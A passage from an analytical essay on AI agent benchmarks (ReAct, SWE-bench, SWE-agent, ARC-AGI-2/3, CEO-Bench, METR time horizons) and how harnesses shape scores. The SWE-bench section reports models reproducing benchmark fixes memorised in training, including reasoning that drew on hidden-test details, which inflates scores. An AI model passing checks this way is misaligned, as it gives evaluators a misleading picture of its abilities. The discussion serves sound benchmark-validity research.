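The 11-crossing River Crossing puzzle is better evidence on that question. A model that got 99% of its crossings right would solve it about 90% of the time. To fail 19 times out of 20 through independent mistakes, a model would have to get nearly a quarter of its crossings wrong, and the length of the solution can't explain an error rate that high. The models Apple tested were more likely failing to find a sequence that satisfied the rules, or to check it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did find a valid sequence, but it may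 have recognised the puzzle, which is a variant of a much older one.

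## Search and software repair: what tools add

The models in Apple's puzzle experiments had no tools, so they got no signal when a move broke the rules. But an agent can read the result of each tool call before choosing its next step. Researchers have measured the effect of this by giving the same models the same problems with and without tools, first on Wikipedia questions and later on software repair.

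### One question, two searches

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. They prompted the model without retraining it, using six human-written examples of a person alternating between thoughts and actions. PaLM could search for a page, look up a word or phrase on that page, or finish with an answer. A search returned the page's first five sentences or, if there was no such page, five similar titles.

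One question was about the author David Chanoff, who had collaborated with a US Navy admiral. Under which president did the admiral serve as ambassador to the United Kingdom? PaLM wrote that it needed to search for Chanoff and find the admiral. It searched for "David Chanoff", and the harness returned the opening of his page. Its next search was for William J. Crowe, a name it presumably took from that page. After reading the result, it wrote that Crowe had served under Bill Clinton and gave that as its answer. (The published record is shortened and leaves out the thought between the two searches.)

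In another run, a search for "goddess frigg" found no page and returned a list of similar titles. Based on that result, PaLM wrote that it should search for "Frigg" instead.

In symbols, the model chooses action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, where the context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

contains every earlier action $a$ and every observation $o$ returned by the harness. ReAct counts a thought as one more kind of action, which extends the context but gets no observation in return. A chain of thought consists only of such actions.

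Before ReAct, OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) used human feedback to train a model to browse the web and answer open-ended questions. Meta's Toolformer (2023) learned when to call tools such as a calculator by training on calls whose results made the following text easier to predict.

### When searching lowered the score

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with prompts that left out the thoughts, the actions or both. They also used FEVER, in which a model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it.

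| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Reasoning only | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Actions only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Reasoning only, most common of 21 answers | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| ReAct, with the 21-answer vote as a fallback | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| The 21-answer vote, with ReAct as a fallback | 34.2% | 64.6% |

On HotpotQA, PaLM did slightly worse with ReAct than when it answered from memory with no reasoning. To find out why, the researchers read 200 runs, half with ReAct and half with reasoning only. Invented facts or thoughts caused 56% of the failures with reasoning only and none of those with ReAct. But in 23% of ReAct's failures, the search returned nothing useful, and in 47% the model reasoned badly, often by repeating the same thoughts and actions. The search tool was deliberately weak, so a better one might have changed the result.

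Even a correct answer could come from a bad search. When asked which board game came out first, San Marco or About Time, PaLM found a district of Venice and a 2013 film instead of the games. It still answered San Marco, which matched the answer key.

Written thoughts mattered more in longer tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house, one task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. Without written thoughts, PaLM picked up a knife and tried to clean it before going to the sink. The game returned "Nothing happens", and PaLM kept going round the same countertops. With written thoughts, PaLM picked up the knife, wrote that it next had to go to the sink, and completed the task. Using the best of six prompts for each method, it succeeded in 71% of games with thoughts and 45% without. In a simulated online shop, the success rates were 40.0% with thoughts and 30.1% without, compared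 with 59.6% for expert humans.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) instead attributes the ALFWorld results to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the test tasks. It finds that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, can disrupt the method. Similarity alone doesn't easily explain the gap between 71% and 45%, because both prompts used the same example games. But the written thoughts in those examples may have given PaLM a template to copy, which would make its success weaker evidence that it can plan an unfamiliar task.

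### A patch in one reply, or a series of edits

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 problems that users reported in 12 popular Python projects, along with the fixes programmers later made. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass, including at least one that the old code failed. The average project has 438,000 lines, and the average fix changes about 33 of them.

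The models of 2023 couldn't take in that much code, so a conventional search program picked files that shared words with the report. The model then wrote its whole solution in one reply, as a patch listing the lines to remove and add. Claude 2 did best in the original test, solving 1.96% of the problems. Jimenez and colleagues later added GPT-4 Turbo, which solved 1.31%, and Claude 3 Opus, which solved 3.79%.

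*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) then gave the same two models a harness that let them search the project, view a file 100 lines at a time, replace a range of lines and run programs. After each edit, the harness displayed the updated code. If an edit contained certain errors, such as invalid syntax, the harness discarded it and showed the model what was wrong. A run ended when the model submitted its work or had used $4 worth of computation.

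GPT-4 Turbo now solved 12.47% of the problems, a gain of 11.2 percentage points, and Claude 3 Opus solved 10.46%, a gain of 6.7 points. Neither model's parameters had changed, so the gains must come from the change in setup.

### How much of the gain comes from the loop

SWE-agent differs in several ways from asking a model for a single reply. Yang and colleagues tested some of these differences separately with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 relatively self-contained problems. In the intermediate versions, the model worked in a loop but had only an ordinary Linux command line, with or without a worked demonstration in the prompt.

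| Setup | Solved | Average cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Command line, no demonstration | 7.33% | $0.79 |
| Command line, with demonstration | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent's own commands | 18.00% | $1.67 |

The total gain was 15.3 points. A plain loop accounts for 4.7 of them without the demonstration and 8.3 with it, or about 30% to 54% of the gain. The last 7 points came from commands designed for a language model. These commands would be useless without a loop, so it makes sense to treat the loop as necessary for the whole gain.

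Besides letting the model correct its mistakes, the loop changed the format of the answer. On the full benchmark, only 26.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's single-reply patches were well enough formed to apply to the code. An agent avoids these formatting errors by editing the files directly. But only about one in twenty of the patches that did apply solved the problem, so bad formatting can't fully explain why single replies failed.

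Another obstacle was finding the right code. With room for 27,000 tokens, the search program missed every relevant file in almost half of the problems. In another test, Jimenez and colleagues showed the models the lines that the real fix had changed, plus 15 lines on either side. Claude 3 Opus then solved 9.39% of the problems in a single reply, close to the 10.46% it solved as an agent. For that model, most of the benefit of the loop could have come from finding the right code. With the same help, GPT-4 solved only 3.4%, far below the 12.47% that GPT-4 Turbo solved in SWE-agent, so better searching probably explains much less of GPT-4 Turbo's gain.

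A fairer test would also give both methods the same budget. For the cost of one successful SWE-agent run, GPT-4 Turbo could have written about a dozen separate patches, and some of them might have worked. But choosing the right one would have required checking them, which the agent could do by running the code.

Giving the model more information sometimes lowered its score. When Yang and colleagues replaced the summarised search results with a tool that showed matches one at a time, the score on the 300 problems fell from 18.0% to 12.0%. This was lower than the score with no special search command (15.7%), because the model tended to go through every match and use up its budget. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines lowered the score from 18.0% to 12.7%.

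### Why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark

Developers later mostly used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that OpenAI and a group of software engineers selected in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on this set. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

The first was that some tests rejected correct solutions. Engineers examined 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. The audit covered only these harder problems, so the rate for the full set of 500 is probably lower, but the flawed problems in the audit alone make up about 16% of the set.

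The other was that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of particular problems or their fixes, in some cases word for word. On another problem, GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that the project's developers had later added a parameter called `edit_only`, which the hidden tests required but the description didn't ask for.

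OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but a later audit by OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

These problems make recent scores hard to interpret, since a model that has memorized a fix may need few of the steps the benchmark was meant to test. They affect the comparison between single replies and SWE-agent less. Both setups used GPT-4 Turbo, and a memorized fix should have helped at least as much when the model had to write a patch in a single reply.

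### Information, computation and feedback

Tools can give a model information it doesn't have, such as facts that changed after its training. One HotpotQA question was about the size of a hotel that had expanded since the answer key was written. Yao and colleagues compared four prompting methods on this question, and only ReAct found the current figure, which would have been scored as wrong against the outdated key.

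Tools can also replace a long series of unreliable steps with an exact calculation. In the Sputnik example, a short program subtracts the dates without missing a leap day, and a program can print a Tower of Hanoi solution without making a mistake partway through. The model still has to write the program correctly. If it enters the wrong launch date, the answer will be wrong even though the subtraction is exact.

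Feedback is useful because it can expose a mistake before later steps build on it. Take the earlier example of a 50-step solution, in which a model that gets each step right with probability $p = 0.9$ succeeds about once in 200 attempts. If a tool catches every mistake and the model can try each step up to $k$ times, with independent attempts, its chance of success becomes

$$\left(1 - (1-p)^k\right)^{50}$$

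With two tries per step, this is about 61%, and with three it is about 95%. A reliable check with one retry therefore helps this model as much as training that raises its per-step accuracy from 90% to 99%.

Feedback does not always reveal what went wrong. SWE-agent's syntax check catches a missing bracket but not a misunderstanding of the bug, and the model never sees the tests that decide its score. Repeated attempts may also fail in the same way. When PaLM acted without writing out its thoughts, it repeatedly failed to clean a knife. Each failure returned only "Nothing happens", and the model never worked out the reason.

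### Who chooses the next step

The two ways of attempting SWE-bench also illustrate the difference between a workflow and an agent. In the single-reply version, a programmer set the order of steps in advance: search for files, build the prompt, have the model write a patch, apply it and run the tests. The issue report affected which files the search returned, but no result could make the system search again. In SWE-agent, the model could read a file and, depending on what it contained, search for others.

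A programmer usually makes some of the choices and leaves the rest to the model. On HotpotQA, ReAct required the model to alternate between thoughts and actions but let it choose what to search for and when to finish. In ALFWorld, the model also chose when to write a thought.

The best HotpotQA and FEVER scores came from switching between searching and reasoning from memory, according to rules that Yao and colleagues wrote. One rule switched from ReAct to a vote among sampled answers if ReAct had not answered within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. The other switched from the vote to ReAct if fewer than half of the sampled answers agreed. Yao and colleagues write that they "let the model decide when to switch", but the model's output triggered the switch without the model choosing it.

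A system can score well on software repair without choosing its own steps. In 2024, Xia and colleagues published Agentless, which takes a model through a fixed sequence of locating the fault, writing repairs and checking them. It did better on SWE-bench Lite than the open-source agents of the time, at low cost.

### From prompted to trained tool use

PaLM learned ReAct's format from a few examples in its prompt, but smaller versions of the model struggled to. For the versions with 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods on HotpotQA. It became the best method after Yao and colleagues trained these models on 3,000 successful ReAct runs. The trained 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the 62-billion-parameter model prompted with any of the four methods. Yao and colleagues suggest that training on searches teaches a model how to find facts, whereas training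 on answers mainly teaches it to memorise them.

Developers now train reasoning models to use tools. OpenAI, for example, used reinforcement learning to train o3, released in April 2025, to call tools in the middle of its reasoning. Rewarding correct final answers makes helpful tool calls more common, as it does with helpful written steps, so the model can learn when to use a tool as well as how to write the call.

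*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on longer jobs. It has 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, including software development and company research. In one scenario, the agent builds the board game Gomoku and adds features to it over five tasks, so poor early work can cause trouble later. On average, a scenario takes about 90 tool calls, or roughly 21 per task, and about a million tokens.

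The score is the percentage of a task's criteria that the agent meets. Five closed models averaged 48.4%, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, scored 56.5%. Four open models, which anyone can download, averaged 32.1%.

The agents had a good deal of help in reaching these scores. When an agent meets less than 60% of the criteria for a task, another model, acting as the user, lists the criteria the agent failed and explains why. GPT-5.2's pass rate was 28.1% with up to one round of this feedback and 53.1% with up to two. DeepSeek-V3.2's pass rate was 9.4% in both cases, apparently because it couldn't use the feedback to fix its mistakes.

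### Does the harness solve the problem?

If the same model solves 2.67% of problems in one setup and 18% in another, a sceptic can argue that the credit belongs to the people who designed the better setup. To build the better setup, Yang and colleagues studied GPT-4 Turbo's mistakes on practice problems, added commands and safeguards to prevent them, and tried many settings.

AgencyBench also supports this argument. Li and colleagues ran six models on ten of its scenarios in three harnesses: their own, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

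| Model | AgencyBench harness | Anthropic harness | OpenAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4% | 53.5% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8% | 71.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 44.6% | 37.7% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45.8% | 54.4% | 43.0% |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% |

Changing the harness can change which model comes first. GPT-5.2 beats Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6 points in the researchers' own harness but loses to it by 17.8 points in Anthropic's. The test used only ten scenarios, but a 20-point difference between harnesses for one model is hard to dismiss, and an even larger difference has since been found on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Li and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's model and harness suit each other because the company optimised them together.

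The table is also evidence against the sceptic, because if the harness were solving the problems, the choice of model shouldn't matter much. Within any one harness, the best and worst models are 23 to 27 points apart. A single model's score varies by 11 points on average across harnesses, and Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changes. These figures don't measure the relative importance of model and harness, since the range across six models will tend to be wider than the range across three harnesses.

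For the same reason, scores from different harnesses don't show which model is better. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, which complicates comparisons with earlier results. One remedy is to run every model in the same simple harness, as the maintainers of SWE-bench did that month. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the results partly because they didn't come from the companies selling the models.

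The kind of help a harness gives also matters. AgencyBench's simulated user names the criteria that the agent has failed, so an agent that then meets them has solved an easier problem than the original. SWE-agent's commands, by contrast, are the same for all 2,294 problems and contain no information about any particular bug. They make the code easier to search and harder to damage, but the model still has to work out which of the 438,000 lines to change and what to write.

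## ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3: one answer against many moves

Unlike a SWE-bench problem, which comes with a report of what is wrong, a game in ARC-AGI-3 comes with no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the aim by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the games, also publishes ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that each require one finished answer. It designed both tests to be easy for ordinary people and to require only basic ideas such as objects and symmetry. A model that does well on the puzzles and badly on the games may be good at producing answers but bad at working out a long series of moves, though the gap could have other causes.

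### A grid to complete

An ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells and use ten colours.

In a made-up example, the first grid of each pair has a row of small coloured shapes along the top, each with one, two or three holes, and larger grey shapes below. In the second grid, each grey shape takes the colour of the small shape with the same number of holes. The colours in the top row change from pair to pair, so a solver that has learned "two holes means blue" will get the test grid wrong.

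The solver has two tries at the test grid, and a try counts only if every cell is right. The score is the percentage of tasks solved, regardless of how the solver reached the answers. ARC Prize tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people, who took about five minutes per task on average.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, was the first major change of format since the series began in 2019 (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The player sees a 64×64 grid in 16 colours and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

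ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one game, cd82, in which one key rotates a bucket and another applies paint. The player must use both to copy a small picture. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the rotation by its fourth move and the paint by its sixth, but it never combined them into a plan, and it scored 0%. GPT-5.5 treated the game as a sand simulation.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If a typical person completes a level in $h$ moves on a first attempt and the model takes $a$, the credit for that level is

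$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that matches a person's ten moves gets full credit. With 20 moves it gets 25%, and with 100 it would get 1%. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as moves, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. (The printed formula in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but its text gives the limit as 115%, as does *VISTA* (2026), which tests a harness on these games.)

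Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, and an unfinished level earns nothing. A model that completed the first three levels in as many moves as a person and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%. In official tests, ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times as many moves on a level as a person. The final score is the average over all the games.

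ARC Prize writes that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. But OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

### The gap between the two tests

By February 2026, the best verified score on ARC-AGI-2 was 84.6%. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among the leading models, 0.50%, according to the April revision of the paper *ARC-AGI-3*. If every game had five levels, a model could score 0.50% by completing only the first level, at the human pace, in about four of the 55 games.

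Those two scores came from different models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) offers the cleanest comparison because it gives both scores for one model at the same reasoning setting. In July, Opus 5 scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. Two weeks earlier, GPT-5.6 had a wider gap. The other pairs below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that runs to 20 November 2026.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
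|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 (High) | 24 July | 88.3% | 30.16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

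The gap has closed for the strongest models, but a good ARC-AGI-2 score is still a poor predictor of a score on the games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, are about two points apart on the puzzles and 70 points apart on the games. Test conditions may explain some of this difference, because the table doesn't label the harness and the two scores in a pair may come from different reasoning settings.

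The tests differ in familiarity as well as in the number of moves. Developers had known the puzzle format since 2019, while the games were new. ARC Prize suspects that leading models have had a great deal of training on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it. During a test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour names for the numbers in the grids, although the prompt contained neither those names nor any mention of ARC-AGI. The private tasks are kept out of training, but a model trained on enough similar tasks may have little left to work out. Familiarity therefore probably explains part of the gap in March.

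Still, the recorded games show difficulties that a puzzle with one answer wouldn't reveal. ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Most often, a model saw correctly what a key did but didn't turn this into a rule for the whole game. Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Frogger. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That belief would have done no harm in a puzzle with a single answer, but it ruined the second level, where the model kept clicking on the targets instead of pushing shapes into matching places.

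### What the harness let the model remember

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly, from 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, which ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced as a record, to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.16% for Opus 5. OpenAI then objected that the official harness had held its model back. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

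OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which shortens old history and which Codex also uses. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the private games, which are harder. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones, so the comparison doesn't show that it beat Opus 5.

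François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that general settings available to every customer were fair, but a harness made for the benchmark was not. ARC Prize had good reason to worry about such harnesses. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had developed on a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The 97.1% shows that the model could read the grids and enter its moves, so the test's format didn't cause its failure without the harness.

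ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing long conversations, which for OpenAI are preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from both harnesses for that model, which OpenAI released in September.

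| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted jump from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.9% for Astra compares scores from two different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

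With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting hardly mattered. The adapter raised the score by more than 60 points even with reasoning set to "none" (bottom row), when there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve. Preserved reasoning therefore can't explain the whole gain. Keeping a fuller record of the game, even in summary, probably helps a great deal by itself.

The 62.7% measures how well Astra plays when it has to decide what will matter later and write it down. This is the better figure for comparing companies' models, and ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should manage under these conditions. The 99.9% measures Astra together with the memory features that its users also get. This figure is more relevant to whether such a system can solve a long, unfamiliar problem, since a person playing the games also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago.

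At the maximum setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it didn't get its high score by trying everything. It also wrote down plans. In one game it devised a shorthand for moving parts of different colours and listed in order which to extend, retract and shorten, and by how much. In another harness, where it could run code, it wrote programs to solve a maze, to handle combat and moving guards, and to check its predictions against the screen.

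The efficiency applies only to the number of moves. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses.

Later models have matched Astra, with GPT-6.2 scoring 100.00% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% in the November results. Most of these high scores probably come from the Provider Adapter, since the table lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches Astra's score on that harness. ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence, and it repeated this about Astra. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and a developer could train a model on many similar games, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the puzzles.

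### Long reasoning behind a single grid

ARC-AGI-2, like ARC-AGI-3, can test problem solving, even though it marks only one answer, because it doesn't limit how a model reaches that answer. In a 2025 table by ARC Prize, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which answered without extended reasoning, scored 0.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4 scored 8.6% when it could reason for up to 16,000 tokens first. These are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference, but all the high scores since then have come from models that reason at length.

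A solver can also produce a candidate grid, test the rule behind it on the examples, and revise it many times before submitting anything. ARC Prize (2025) calls this a refinement loop and credits it with much of that year's progress. The solver submits one grid, but may take more steps to produce it than it would in a whole game of ARC-AGI-3.

A system can also make many moves without much reasoning. Before the launch, ARC Prize held a contest on three unseen games. The winner, with 12.58%, was a small network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture and tried those first. It had no model of the goal. ARC Prize penalises extra moves to guard against this sort of search. The penalty works fairly well, but a model can still complete a level quickly for the wrong reason, as happened in ka59.

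Neither format shows conclusively whether a system solved a problem in steps. For a puzzle, the evidence has to come from comparing a model's performance with and without reasoning, or from altering the reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did. The games provide more evidence because each move tests the model's hypothesis about the rules, and a later level can show that the hypothesis was wrong.

### Running a company for 500 days

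In ARC-AGI-3, a player who completes a level knows at once that something worked. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a simulation from Princeton University, gives no such signal. A model runs NovaMind, a fictional software company that starts with no customers and $1 million in cash, for 500 simulated days. The model's score is the cash left at the end. If the balance falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

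The model writes programs that use 34 tools, for example to set prices, buy advertising, fund research or bargain with large customers. It can also query a database of 19 tables. The simulator hides the satisfaction and willingness to pay of 26 customer groups, so the model has to infer them from cancellations, support requests and social media posts. Spending reduces the balance immediately, but the revenue it brings may arrive weeks later. A competitor also keeps raising customers' expectations.

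At the start of each simulated week, the harness erases the record of earlier actions and leaves only the instructions and a memory file that the model can edit. The model must therefore select the information it will need later, as it must with the Standard harness in ARC-AGI-3.

The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* covers the results as first published in June 2026. Chen and colleagues later revised them and added newer models. Each figure below is the final cash from the best of three runs.

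| System | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | $11.31 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $0.03 million |
| Fixed rule, no language model | $15.76 million | $15.76 million |

In both versions, only three models ended above $1 million in their best run. The fixed rule beat all the other models in June, and it beat every model in the revision. The rule keeps prices and product tiers constant, spends its advertising and development money on a few customer groups, and adjusts computing capacity to recent use.

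The comparison favors the rule, though, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of it in the simulator and reported the best. Its settings therefore already contain a good deal of information about which prices and customers are profitable. A model had to learn this during a single run, in which a bad experiment could bankrupt the company. The rule's result shows that a company can do well in this simulation without continually changing strategy, but not that a fixed rule would beat a model in a market new to both.

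In turn, taking the best of three runs favors the models. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt at around day 190 in both of its other runs, so its $11.31 million is better evidence of what it can do than of what it usually does.

Unlike a short game, the test can measure whether a model keeps to a sensible course when it learns only much later whether a decision was right. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 forecast their cash four weeks ahead far more accurately than three of the weakest models. They also put more of their advertising into the channel that worked best for each customer group. Fable 5 was still revising its plans near the end, while Opus 4.7 turned early to cutting costs and waiting.

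The changing market seems to add at least as much difficulty as the number of days. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tested finished above its starting balance, but removing the competitor made the full task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The scoring also affects what counts as good management, because the simulation rewarded final cash. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420 of its best run, and Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers around the middle. Losing every customer would be disastrous for a real company, but a model that winds down the business in time may be managing it well under this scoring.

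*CEO Arena* (2026) has since had eight models compete with one another in 27 simulated markets, also for 500 days. Its fixed rule, which its designers likewise chose in advance by a search, never went bankrupt and came fourth of the nine competitors. Three of the models did better on average over 24 runs each. This is stronger evidence than a single good run that some models can now outperform a well-chosen rule, though in a different simulation.

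## METR's time horizon: measuring problem solving by task length

A percentage on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to compare with a company's final balance in CEO-Bench or a score for counting coin flips. METR, which ran the experiment with difficult hints, puts different tasks on one scale by timing how long skilled people take to do them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half of the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

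METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

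The models did much worse on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had them design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So "a working week" describes tasks with a checkable result and is much less informative about other work that would take a person a week.

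### How METR turns success rates into hours

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in March 2025 with 170 tasks, mostly in software. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, 66 of these are single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 take from about a minute to 30 hours, and the last seven are machine-learning research problems that take at least eight hours.

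The researchers had people with relevant skills do the tasks. They measured each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. For tasks without a successful attempt, they estimated the length. They then ran each model on the tasks several times, in a harness with tools, and used programs to score the results.

The last step is to fit a curve to each model's successes and failures:

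$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon (the value of $t$ at which the formula gives one half) and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time. If $h$ is 60 minutes and $\beta$ is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

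Time horizons grew roughly exponentially across models released from 2019 to early 2025, doubling about every seven months. The best models of early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that took people less than four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single action. Researchers found the same in the Tower of Hanoi experiments, where models went wrong even when they were given the method.

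### One curve for quick answers and long jobs

GPT-2 and GPT-3 had time horizons of about 2 and 9 seconds. Estimates this short depend on single-step tasks that a model can answer in one short reply, while the longest depend on agents that make many tool calls. The early models could do little more than give single-shot answers, so putting them on the same trend line as systems that work through long problems treats the difference as one of degree.

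This view has some merit. A long job consists of many short replies, so a model that rarely makes mistakes on short tasks has a better chance of finishing long ones. The time a task takes humans also turned out to predict models' success well, which was not guaranteed.

The time a person needs for a task doesn't show how many dependent steps it has. In Sinha and colleagues' addition task, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy. A person who took five seconds over each number would need about three hours. Finding an obscure bug might also take three hours but involve only a dozen decisions, each depending on the last. METR's scale would give both tasks the same length, even though a hundred people could share the additions.

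The scale also doesn't distinguish between recalling an answer and working it out. A person might spend five minutes looking up the dates in the Sputnik example and counting the days. A model that had seen the figure in training could write "4,307" immediately and get credit for a five-minute task.

A long horizon also does not guarantee success on tasks that people find easy. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours but scored 0.50% on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

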